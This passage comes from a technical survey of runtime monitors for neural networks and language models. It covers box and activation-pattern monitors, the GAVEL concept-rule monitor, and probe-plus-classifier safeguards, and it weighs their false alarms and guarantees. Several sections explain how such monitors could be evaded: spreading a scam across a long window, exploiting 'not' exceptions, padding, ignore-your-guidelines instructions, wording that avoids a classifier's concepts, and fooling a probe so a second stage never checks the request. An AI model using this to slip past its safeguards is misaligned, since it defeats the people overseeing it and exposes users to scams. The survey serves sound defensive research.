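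The trade-off is sometimes better than this. For a monitor that covered only the "stop sign" class of a traffic sign network, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 3 cut the share of images flagged from 32.92% to 4.58%. The monitor still flagged about three quarters of the errors it had flagged at $\gamma = 0$, and more than half of its warnings now coincided with errors. Cheng and colleagues suggest using a separate set of labelled images to choose $\gamma$, raising it until a warning is likely to coincide with an error.

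A fixed Hamming distance treats all neurons alike, even though a slight change in lighting may flip some and not others. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports this problem with a vehicle on a laboratory race track, where small changes in the light caused too many false alarms. Its algorithm therefore computes in advance, for each training image, a lower bound $l_j$ and an upper bound $u_j$ on the value of neuron $j$ when every input number may change by up to $\Delta$. A box monitor then expands its box to include the whole interval from $l_j$ to $u_j$. An on-off monitor admits both states of the neuron if the interval includes values on both sides of the threshold.

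A monitor built this way provably never warns about an input whose numbers are all within $\Delta$ of those for a single training image. On the track, the false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. With a camera that takes ten pictures a second, this means a false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16, which is still a lot for a car. Cheng also found monitors with no false alarms, but some of these hardly ever warned about anything.

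### A familiar activation and a correct answer

Once the designer has fixed the region, checking whether a vector lies in it takes a few comparisons, and the result is always correct. Cheng and colleagues call this a "sure guarantee", in contrast to the probabilistic guarantees of statistical detectors. If their monitor warns, the new pattern differs from every recorded pattern for that class in more than $\gamma$ of the watched neurons. This gives a safety property with an exact predicate: the car never acts on a classification whose activation lies outside the region. A monitor that can block the car's next action can enforce this property.

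Boxes give a weaker guarantee because a vector inside one may lie in a gap between the vectors used to build it, as (0.58, 0.56) does in the single box above. A vector outside every box still matches none of the vectors used to build them.

The designer wants the classification to be right, but the monitor cannot check that. An ordinary monitor can read the state of the program it watches. However, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan point out in their tutorial, a monitor in a moving car has no true answer about whether a pedestrian is in front of the camera to compare with the classifier's output.

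On MNIST, the familiarity of an activation pattern was an unreliable guide to whether the network's answer was right. At distance 0, the monitor accepts only patterns that exactly match one recorded from a correctly classified training image of the predicted class. It still accepted 31% of the network's errors, and 89% of the images it flagged as unfamiliar were classified correctly.

According to Henzinger and colleagues, a warning proves an error if the boxes have converged, meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. If the network then assigns an image to a class but the image's vector lies outside that class's boxes, the image can't belong to the class, because otherwise the boxes would already contain its vector. But no finite collection of images can establish convergence. Even with converged boxes, acceptance doesn't prove that the classification is correct,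 since an object of an unknown class may produce a vector inside a box.

### Prophecy: from activations to outputs

A recorded region says where activations have been, without saying what the network does with them. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that looks for patterns that imply something about the output. Its rules have the form

$$\forall x:\ \sigma(F_\ell(x)) \Rightarrow P(F(x))$$

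where $F_\ell(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ for the input $x$, $F(x)$ is the output, $\sigma$ is a list of conditions on single neurons, and $P$ is a property such as "the output is 5".

To find such rules, the tool records the activations for many inputs and notes whether $P$ holds for each. It then fits a decision tree, which sorts the inputs by testing one neuron after another against a threshold. If all the inputs that reach the end of a branch have the same label, the tool combines the tests along that branch into a rule. A solver, a program that answers logical questions about networks, then searches for an input that satisfies $\sigma$ but not $P$. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the rule is proved. If it finds one or runs out of time, the tool narrows the region and tries again.

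For an MNIST network, the solver took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that covered 4,332 training images. The proof applies within bounds on the pixels and activations that the tool took from those images. For a rule for the digit 2, the solver had ruled out six of the nine other digits after 20 minutes and timed out on the remaining three. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced the method, had applied it to a network that advises drones on avoiding collisions. For that network, the solver proved one rule about an inner layer, after two rounds of narrowing, and 3,600 rules that were more specific.

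These proofs cover only the network's output, so the rule for 5 guarantees that the network will answer "5" but not that the image shows a 5. They are also of little use in a runtime monitor, which can wait for the output instead. The rules are more useful for explaining the network's behaviour, or for skipping the remaining layers once a proved pattern appears.

To detect errors, Prophecy learns a different set of rules from examples of correct and incorrect answers, then combines their votes on each new input. Nobody can prove these rules from the network alone, because whether an answer is correct depends on the true label. Monitors that learn from a network's past errors can still be useful. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024) compares Prophecy with two such tools, one of which, SelfChecker, caught 64% of the errors of a network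 that classified small photographs, with a false alarm rate of 3%.

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions, looking for rules that predict whether it will classify a picture of a car or truck correctly. CLIP was right on 67% of the test images to which the main rule for correct answers applied. The published rates imply that it was also right on 67% of the whole test set (100 of 149 images), so the numbers don't support the researchers' view that the results show potential. The rules are also hard for a person to assess because they set thresholds for numbered neurons, such as neuron 139,445, rather than for named concepts.

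### Box monitors on language models

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) applied the box monitor to a language model in *LoRA-BAM*. They fine-tuned a small model, with half a billion weights, on medical exam questions using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The monitor reads the 32 numbers that one of these matrices produces for a question, and rejects the question if they lie outside every box. This is meant to filter out questions beyond what the model has been fine-tuned for.

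A tight box rejects many medical questions when they are reworded. The designers therefore trained the model to produce similar vectors for different wordings, and extended each side of a box by $\Delta$ times the neuron's standard deviation within the cluster. For the last row of the table, they set $\Delta$ so that the monitor accepted 95% of a separate set of medical questions.

| Margin $\Delta$ | Reworded medical questions rejected | Anatomy questions rejected | Law questions rejected |
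|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 77% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 93% | 99% |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 98% |
| set for 95% acceptance | 3% | 55% | 95% |

Widening the boxes only slightly reduces rejections of law questions, which are far from medicine, but greatly reduces rejections of anatomy questions, which are close to it. At the same 95% setting, a standard statistical detector that fits one ellipsoid to all the data rejected only 25% of the anatomy questions and did about as well on law. Wu and colleagues used only 100 questions per subject and few random seeds. They also measured only rejections, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have answered the rejected questions badly. Nor does rejecting anatomy questions show that the boxes would catch dangerous requests, since one phrased in medical language might well fall inside a box.

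*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) combines the two older constructions by clustering training inputs according to the Hamming distance between their on-off patterns and drawing a box around each cluster. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) targets misuse more directly. It measures how much a language model's activations change from one layer to the next, and treats unusual jumps as signs of a hidden trigger, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safety training) or instructions planted by an attacker. But it has no recorded region to check against, so its result is a statistical estimate, like a probe's.

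## GAVEL: logical rules over concepts read from activations

Developers want safety policies that forbid things like phishing emails or tax scams, but a box drawn around recorded activations only gives a monitor an exact test of whether an activation is familiar. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) lets developers write such policies as logical rules over named concepts, like "threaten" and "taxation". A classifier detects these concepts in a language model's activations as the model writes. The result is close to Schneider's security automaton, with concepts as the events.

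### How a concept becomes a signal

Rozenfeld and colleagues call these concepts cognitive elements. They use 23, of which seven are directives to the user (click a link, send money), three are tasks (create content, build trust, write a database query), six are behaviours (threaten, pose as a human) and seven are topics (taxation, payment tools). To teach the classifier an element, the developer

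1. collects a few hundred short texts that express it, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threats,
2. gives each text to the model with an instruction to think about the element while revising the text,
3. records the model's activations as it writes the revision,
4. trains the classifier on these activations, labelled with the element.

The instruction in step 2 helps. When the researchers simply fed the texts to the model, the classifier was less accurate.

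GAVEL reads activations from the attention part of each layer. For Mistral-7B, a small model with public weights, the monitor joins the attention outputs of a block of middle and later layers into one vector per token. When it used MLP activations instead, average detection across the misuse categories fell from 96% to 82%, and false alarms on harmless conversations rose from 1% to 20%.

The classifier is a small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier tokens as it reads. It processes the text in segments of five tokens and gives every element its own score between 0 and 1, so one token can count as both a threat and a mention of tax. Each training text was meant to isolate a single element, but 54% of the malicious conversations that the monitor detected had tokens with several elements. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) independently shows the same ability in a small example,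 where separate probes for ambition and investigation tracked both concepts through one text, including a sentence that implied each concept in a different part.

### From scores to a rule

An element counts as present at a token if its score exceeds a threshold. The monitor keeps a list of the elements that have appeared in a window of the last $N$ tokens. At token $t$, the entry $s_t[c]$ is 1 if element $c$ has appeared anywhere in

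$$W_t = \{\max(1,\, t-N+1), \dots, t\}$$

and 0 otherwise. In the experiments the window usually covers the whole conversation, so an element that has appeared once stays on the list until the end.

A rule is a formula over this list, built from "and", "or" and "not", and it fires when the formula becomes true. The rule for tax scams is simply "threaten and taxation". The rule for phishing is

$$c_8 \wedge (c_2 \vee c_6 \vee c_{20})$$

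where $c_8$ is creating content, $c_2$ is telling someone to click or enter something, $c_6$ is telling someone to provide something, and $c_{20}$ is personal information.

Developers write a readable version of the rule, which a program translates into the formula. For phishing, the readable version in the paper lists directives to click, to grant and to give personal information. But "grant" is the name of a different element, $c_5$, which covers giving someone permissions or remote access. A message telling the victim to approve remote access to a computer would break the readable rule but might not trigger the formula. The last element, $c_{20}$, doesn't match its description either. The list of elements defines it as a topic, the presence of sensitive personal data, so text that requests nothing, such as a CV with a home address, could trigger the rule.

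### The phishing rule as an automaton

For this rule, the monitor needs to track only whether content creation has been detected and whether any of the other three elements ("bait" for short) has been detected. This takes three states. Each cell of the table gives the next state, depending on which elements the classifier detects for the current token.

| Current state | Neither | Content only | Bait only | Both |
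|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ (neither seen so far) | $q_0$ | $q_C$ | $q_B$ | stop |
| $q_C$ (content seen) | $q_C$ | $q_C$ | stop | stop |
| $q_B$ (bait seen) | $q_B$ | stop | $q_B$ | stop |

Suppose a user asks how parcel companies handle missed deliveries, and then asks for a notice to send to customers. Each row of the table stands for several tokens, to keep the table short.

| Model's output | Elements reported | State before | Monitor's response | State after |
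|---|---|---|---|---|
| an explanation of missed deliveries | none | $q_0$ | allow | $q_0$ |
| "Dear customer, your parcel is waiting." | create content | $q_0$ | allow | $q_C$ |
| "We tried to deliver it this morning." | create content | $q_C$ | allow | $q_C$ |
| "Click here to choose a new time." | create content, click | $q_C$ | stop | none |

If the answer streams to the user, they already have most of the notice when the rule fires and can add a link by hand.

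A real parcel company might send the same notice. In that case the classifier has made no mistake and the monitor has applied the rule correctly, but the rule is too broad.

The monitor needs little memory to check all nine rules together. If the window covers the whole conversation, there are at most $2^{23}$ possible lists, so the monitor can store the current one in 23 bits. A shorter window takes more memory because the monitor must store how long ago each element last appeared.

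### Presence without order

The automaton can reach "stop" from either $q_B$ or $q_C$. For example, a user might ask how to update a browser, and the model answers "click the Help menu". An hour later in the same conversation, the user asks for a blog post about gardening. The rule fires as soon as the classifier detects content creation, although the click instruction and the blog post are unrelated. A shorter window would avoid this false alarm, but a scammer could then evade the rule by spreading the elements of a scam over a longer stretch of text.

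*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) proves that monitors that record which events have happened, but not their order, are weaker than security automata. The proof uses a policy that allows only the runs $abcd$ and $badc$ and their prefixes. Such a monitor records the same set, $\{a, b\}$, after $ab$ and after $ba$. It has to allow $c$ after $ab$ and $d$ after $ba$, so it allows either event in both cases. It therefore allows $abdc$, which the policy forbids.

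Fong's monitors can still enforce some real policies. One is the Chinese Wall policy, under which a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open a competitor's. The monitors can also enforce the policy against sending a message after reading private data, because they check the current event against the set of past events and block a message if that set contains such a read.

GAVEL's rules can't even tell which of two events came first. The monitor adds the current token's elements to the list before it evaluates the formula, so the list is the same whether the agent sent a message before or after reading a file. If the elements included "message sent" and "private data read", the rule "message and read" would stop the meeting-scheduling agent when it opened the customer's file, just because it had earlier asked a colleague which day suited. The rules also can't count, so they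 can't express a limit such as "no more than two requests for payment details".

The limit comes from the rule language, which a developer could replace while keeping the classifier. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes TemporalGuard, a system that treats a conversation as a run, turns its messages into true-or-false statements, and checks them against rules written in a temporal logic that can refer to the past. Such a rule can distinguish a message before a read from a message after one. It can't directly limit a rate, such as the share of false alarms over a rolling window, because the logic has no arithmetic. Rozenfeld and colleagues expect their rule language to grow in this direction.

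### Rules that contain "not"

The rule language allows "not", but none of the nine rules uses it. Without "not", detecting more elements cannot make a true formula false, so if the window covers the whole conversation, a formula that becomes true stays true. This fits Schneider's condition that later steps must never repair a violation.

Suppose a developer wants tax advice to come with a referral to an accountant, so they add an element for the referral and write the rule "taxation and not accountant". A model that explains a deduction and ends with the referral does what the developer intended, but the rule fires at the first mention of tax. Stopping the model there would enforce a different policy, that the referral must come first. If the monitor waits, there is no clear point at which to act, since the referral could always be in the next sentence. With a short window, even a referral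 at the start soon drops off the list, and the rule fires in the middle of a compliant answer.

"Not" also reverses the effect of the classifier's errors. If the classifier mistakenly reports a referral, the rule can't fire while that report remains in the window. Attackers could also trigger an exception deliberately. If a rule against racist content made an exception for history lessons, they could begin with a question about history.

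### Nine kinds of misuse

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the monitor on nine kinds of misuse:

- phishing and SQL injection (attacks on databases through malformed queries),
- content that reinforces delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, election propaganda and racist content,
- scams that pose as a tax authority, a romantic partner or an online shop.

GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse dialogues for each category, with 7 to 18 exchanges each, and GPT-5 checked them. The researchers set aside 50 per category to calibrate the thresholds. They also generated 500 harmless but closely related dialogues per category. For racist content, for example, these included questions about the history and culture of an ethnic group.

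They compared GAVEL with nine other safeguards, four of which are in the table. One is a classifier that reads the same kind of activations but has one label per misuse category instead of one per element. Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service read only the text. RepBending fine-tunes the model to refuse. The last two columns cover ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a collection of instructional chats with an assistant, and DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues.

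| Safeguard | Misuse detected (average) | False alarms, related dialogues (average) | False alarms, UltraChat | False alarms, DialogSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 94% | under 1% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| One label per category | 91% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 79% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| RepBending | 77% | 2% | 0% | 12% |
| OpenAI moderation | 40% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

GAVEL's detection rate ranged from 86% for tax scams to 100% for romance scams and anti-LGBTQ content. The comparison with the moderation services is not very informative, because they weren't built for all of these categories. OpenAI's service detected at least 99% of the racist and anti-LGBTQ dialogues but none of the scams. The classifier with one label per category is a fairer comparison. Its false alarm rate was 35% on dialogues related to phishing, where GAVEL had no false alarms, so splitting a category into elements seems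 to reduce false alarms on dialogues that are close to a category but outside it.

GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds per token to the 31.8 milliseconds Mistral-7B took on its own, an increase of less than 1%. The training texts were all in English, but the monitor detected between 83% and 98% of the misuse in a test of four categories in Spanish and Mandarin.

The researchers tested detection but not what the monitor is supposed to do when a rule fires: stop the model, replace its answer with a prepared text or steer its activations. They also did not measure how much of a phishing email the model has written by the time the rule fires. GPT-4.1 wrote both sides of the test dialogues, so the monitored models apparently processed GPT-4.1's answers instead of producing their own.

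### Ordinary conversations

GAVEL's false alarm rate was 0.088 on UltraChat and 0.008 on DialogSum. UltraChat is closer to an assistant's everyday work, so a company that stopped the model at every alarm would interrupt about 88 of every 1,000 harmless conversations. GAVEL also had the highest false alarm rate of the ten safeguards on UltraChat. By comparison, Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

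Oddly, ordinary chats cause more false alarms than dialogues designed to be confusing. One possible reason is that an ordinary chat can trigger any of the nine rules, and four of them need only content creation plus one or two other elements. Another is that GPT-4.1 wrote both the confusing dialogues and the classifier's training texts, while the ordinary chats came from a different source, UltraChat.

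The low false alarm rates on related dialogues also look less stable than the table suggests. For dialogues related to the online shop scam, the paper reports a rate of 0% in the main comparison, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4, and 14% in the test of attention outputs against MLP outputs. The rate seems to depend heavily on how the researchers trained and calibrated each version of the classifier.

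### Attacks on the text and attacks on the classifier

Rozenfeld and colleagues also had GPT-4, a model from 2023, judge the dialogues for the same nine kinds of misuse. On plain dialogues it did about as well as GAVEL, with an average detection rate of 94%. GPT-4's rate fell to 23% when the harmful text was padded with harmless chatter, and to 56% when the dialogue included instructions to ignore its guidelines, while GAVEL's rate stayed at 94% in both cases.

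The whole-conversation window explains part of this. Once an element is on the list, harmless chatter can't remove it, so adding more chatter doesn't dilute the evidence. The same permanence caused the earlier false alarm over a browser question and a blog post. The planted instructions couldn't hijack the recurrent network because it doesn't follow instructions.

Rewriting the conversations to be stealthier had a mixed effect on GAVEL's detection rate. The average was 95%, but the rate for tax scams fell from 86% to 71%, while GPT-4 still caught 91% of them. Perhaps stealthy tax scams contain less that the classifier recognizes as a threat.

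All of these attacks target monitors that read text. An attacker who knows about GAVEL would look for wording that carries out the scam without triggering the classifier. The researchers leave such attacks to future work but expect them to be difficult, because a tax scam is weaker without a threat. Removing every threat may weaken the scam, but the attacker only has to avoid what the classifier counts as a threat.

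### What an auditor can read

Rozenfeld and colleagues base their case for explicit rules on network security, where defenders have long shared rules for tools such as Snort, which inspects network traffic, and YARA, which searches files for signs of malware. They argue that rules over cognitive elements would bring the same benefits to AI safety. An auditor could read exactly what a company forbids, companies could reuse each other's rules, and a developer could revise a rule without retraining. The researchers acknowledge that Boolean rules may seem too rigid for abstract concepts, but argue that critical settings need exact definitions of a violation.

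The rules help auditors, up to a point. When a rule fires, the log shows which elements triggered it and at which tokens, which is far more useful than only a score for "phishing". An auditor can also notice that the phishing rule covers a parcel company's notice, and object. But the rule doesn't show what makes the classifier report a threat. That depends on a few hundred texts, a choice of layers, a threshold and a trained network that takes up about 150 MB of memory.

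The election rule shows how much a classifier's behavior can differ from the rule it is meant to enforce. The rule combines "create content" and "electoral politics", so read literally it forbids a neutral article on how to register to vote. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless election dialogues when given the definitions behind the rules, and none without them. GAVEL flagged 1%. GPT-4 with the definitions probably applied the rule roughly as written, while GAVEL's classifier had probably learned something narrower than the names of the rule's elements suggest, perhaps a campaigning tone. If so, GAVEL did well here because it enforced something narrower than the rule an auditor would read.

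Something similar may have happened with a harmless conversation about database queries, which every safeguard except GAVEL flagged. The researchers explain that GAVEL looks for a model that intentionally writes malformed code, but the element's definition mentions only malformed statements, not intention.

Companies that share a GAVEL rule can also get different verdicts on the same conversation. They share the rule's formula and perhaps its training texts, but each has to train a classifier on its own model's activations, and these classifiers can disagree. A YARA rule that looks for a string of bytes, by contrast, gives the same verdict on the same file wherever it runs. Sharing GAVEL rules and training texts still saves work, since the same ones worked on four models from different developers.

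Rules can be revised without retraining as long as the new rule uses only elements that the classifier already detects. Six of the nine rules require an element that appears in none of the others, such as taxation or electoral politics. A developer who had started with the other eight rules and wanted to add one of these six would have needed new texts and a newly trained classifier. The same limit applied when the researchers tested another kind of misuse, in which an assistant covertly advertises a medical service while giving health advice. The rule needed elements for healthcare and promotion, which are not among the 23. With these elements added, GAVEL detected 73% of the cases, compared with 24% for GPT-4.

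To reduce the work, the researchers built a tool that uses language models to write the rules, the elements and the training texts from a description of the misuse. On samples from existing safety datasets, monitors built this way detected between 76% and 98% of the violations, but they report no false alarm rates for this test. Anyone auditing such a monitor would have to check the generated texts as well as the rules, since the texts determine what each word in a rule means.

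## Probes that guard deployed language models

Companies that run large language models use a simpler design than GAVEL's 23 concepts and set of rules. They train one probe to give a single score for a broad category of misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described such a probe in January 2026. Both pair the probe with a language model that rechecks some of the traffic, because the combination made fewer errors in their tests than either part alone.

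### What the probes read

Anthropic's linear probe joins each token's activations from all layers into one vector and scores every token of the prompt and the answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system, with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through. The all-layer probe flagged more harmless science questions than the language model did.

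The probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate language model with four billion weights takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Google DeepMind's cyberattack probe reads only the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, including any earlier turns of the conversation. A small neural network first transforms each token's vector, and ten attention heads then assign weights to the tokens.

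### Scoring an answer before it is finished

Anthropic's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph about chemistry and only one goes on to discuss nerve agents, ordinary training would label the paragraph harmful in that conversation and harmless in the other, pushing the probe's score for it towards 0.5.

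To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues give the tokens in an exchange unequal weight during training. If $\bar z_t$ is the raw score (before $\sigma$) averaged over the last 16 tokens, the weight of token $t$ is

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'})}$$

A position with an average score of 3 gets about 400 times as much weight as one with an average of −3. The probe can therefore score the harmless paragraph low with almost no penalty, even in the conversation that turns harmful. In a harmless conversation, any high-scoring position gets most of the weight, so training strongly penalizes false alarms.

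In live use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a moving average,

$$m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1}$$

where $z_t$ is the newest token's raw score. This way, it needs to store only one number between tokens.

### Long inputs

How a probe combines token scores matters most when the input is long. Suppose harmful tokens have a raw score of 8 and harmless ones −2. In a 100-token prompt that is half harmful, the average is 3. If the same 50 harmful tokens appear among 900,000 tokens of computer code, the average is −1.999, almost the same as the −2 for the code alone.

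Taking the highest token score instead solves this problem, but then a single stray token can trigger an alarm, and a long prompt is more likely to contain one. A compromise is to average the scores over every run of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average. The 50 harmful tokens still produce a score of 8, but a run with one stray token among nine harmless ones averages only −1.

Kramár and colleagues trained all the probes in the table only on short prompts, then compared these methods on prompts padded with code. The padded harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The last row shows the results for a language model that reads the text.

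| Method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token score for each head | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average, attention-weighted | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The method in the third row is fragile. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token average for their further experiments. Training on long prompts also worked, with 1.3% of attacks missed and 1.2% of harmless prompts flagged, but it was 22 times as expensive. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also produced one that uses the highest score.

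The chosen probe missed a larger share of attacks that another model had disguised than of attacks in long inputs. It missed 42% of disguised attacks, 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 9% of short attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%, 14% and 9%. However, the probe flagged 7% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity, half the rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary short coding requests.

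Anthropic truncated conversations at 20,000 tokens when comparing probe designs, so the results don't show whether its moving average would still work on inputs as long as Google's.

### When the probe hands over

In Anthropic's system, the probe can't refuse a request by itself. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

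$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of requests, roughly 110 times the 0.05% that the system finally flagged. The system can tolerate mistakes in nearly all of these escalations, because a mistake at this stage uses a little extra computation instead of causing a customer to be refused.

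Averaging the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attacks were less correlated than the scores of two language models that Anthropic trained for the same task.

The table compares four generations of the system. Compute use is relative to the first row. A serious jailbreak is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

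| System | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system clearly saves a lot of computation, but the evidence that it is also the hardest to break is much weaker. At the rate in the third row, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, so finding only one is not surprising. Anthropic also changed some of the test questions and the rewards for attackers between tests. The probe system refused slightly more real traffic than the two systems before it.

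Google's design uses two thresholds. Requests with probe scores below the lower one pass, those above the upper one are classified as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the rest. With about 8% of requests going to the language model, the error rate was lower than when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving.

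In both designs, a request with a low probe score never reaches the language model, so an attacker who can fool the probe doesn't also have to fool the language model.

### Probes that do more work on harder inputs

A probe can also save computation without a second model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start from an ordinary linear probe and add terms that capture how activations combine. With terms up to degree $n$, the raw score is

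$$s_n = b + w \cdot h + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot h)^k$$

where the numbers $\lambda_{k,r}$ and the vectors $u_{k,r}$ come from training. Squaring a weighted sum produces products of pairs of activations, so the second-degree terms can respond to two activations being high together, even if neither means much alone. The researchers train one degree at a time and freeze the earlier terms, so the probe still works if it stops early.

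The monitor first computes the linear part, $s_1$. If $\sigma(s_1)$ is close to 0 or 1, it stops. Otherwise it adds the terms of the next degree and checks again. Suppose the monitor stops when the sigmoid of the total is below 0.2 or above 0.8. If the linear part is 0.4, $\sigma(0.4)$ is about 0.60, so the monitor continues. If the second-degree terms add 1.5, the total is 1.9 and $\sigma(1.9)$ is about 0.87, so the monitor stops and flags the prompt.

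On a public dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, the full probe was up to 10% more accurate than a linear one for some models and categories of harm. Stopping early was about as accurate as computing every term, and used only slightly more weights on average than a linear probe. However, Oldfield and colleagues average the activations over the whole prompt before they apply the probe. That kind of averaging did very badly on Google's long inputs, and extra terms can't recover a signal lost in the averaging.

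### What happens on an alarm

Anthropic has since used the same two-stage design for more capable models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, describes a probe that screens all traffic for cyberattacks and a language model that decides, together with the probe, what to block. The company weighted the training data towards long agent tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

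On most of Anthropic's interfaces, an alarm now causes an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer instead of ending the conversation. According to the newsletter Natural 20, developers who connect their own software get a blocked response unless they build this fallback themselves. The newsletter also quotes Anthropic as saying that the fallback occurs in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because it counts sessions instead of requests and covers more topics.

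The fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive because the user still gets an answer, and Anthropic has accepted more false alarms. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, that it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks, and that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests. The classifiers fired consistently on all of Anthropic's cyberattack tests, so Fable 5.1 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. However, those tests measure skill at cyberattacks and don't try to get past the monitor.

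### The release boundary

If an answer streams to the user, the monitor has to find a violation before the text leaves the system. Stopping the model afterwards may limit the damage, but the run has already broken the policy. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, works out what this requires for a simple text filter, which blocks an answer once both halves of a forbidden pair of patterns have appeared. For each new chunk of text, the filter must

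1. add the chunk to the text so far without sending it,
2. check whether any pair is now complete,
3. withhold the chunk and end the answer if so, and otherwise send it.

In Frost's example, the forbidden pair is the whole words "color" and "shape".

| New chunk | Text so far | "color" found | "shape" found | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | yes, for now | no | send |
| "s " | colors | no | no | send |
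| "color " | colors color | yes | no | send |
| "shape" | colors color shape | yes | yes, for now | withhold |

The first match disappears when the next chunk turns "color" into "colors". The filter has to hold back the fourth chunk because it completes the pair, but by then the user has already seen the first three.

The obvious way to run this check is to search the entire text again after each chunk, which gets slow as the answer grows. Frost instead updates a state machine with each new character and proves that both methods block at the same chunk, for any text and any way of dividing it. The two methods gave the same result in all 101,653 test cases. For an answer of 16,384 characters in chunks of 64, the state machine took 30 milliseconds and repeated searching took 97. With chunks of 512 characters, repeated searching was faster.

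The proof applies to fixed patterns in a small pattern language limited to ASCII, the basic English character set. It doesn't cover paraphrases or learned scores. It also doesn't guarantee the same outcome when the same text is split differently. Both methods let "shapes" through if it arrives as one chunk, but if it arrives as "shape" and "s", both block "shape".

A monitor that uses a probe can follow the same three steps, but withholding the chunk that triggers the alarm isn't enough, because a smoothed score rises late. Suppose harmless tokens score −4, harmful ones 4, the threshold is 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. After $n$ harmful tokens, the moving average is

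$$m = 4 - 8 \times 0.9^n$$

which first exceeds 2 at $n = 14$. If the system sends each token as soon as it has checked it, the user has seen 13 harmful tokens by the time of the alarm. Holding back the latest 14 tokens would fix this example at the price of a short delay. It wouldn't help with a set of instructions that looks innocent until the last step. For that, the system would have to hold back the whole answer.

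Cunningham and colleagues describe a flag as blocking all subsequent content, which doesn't affect text the system has already sent. Their test on 7,000 exchanges counts an attack as blocked if the flag comes at any point in the answer, even at the very end, and they acknowledge that this may understate how many attacks succeed. The tests with live attackers are more informative on this point because they measured how much detail the attackers' answers contained. Google's probe avoids this problem because it reads only the prompt.

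### From a good score to a usable alarm

Researchers often summarize a probe's quality with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm.

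One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. The probe read the activations of a small open model just after the model processed a planted instruction, and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. Gao ran each case up to ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe runs set off the monitor, and as detected if any of its unsafe runs did.

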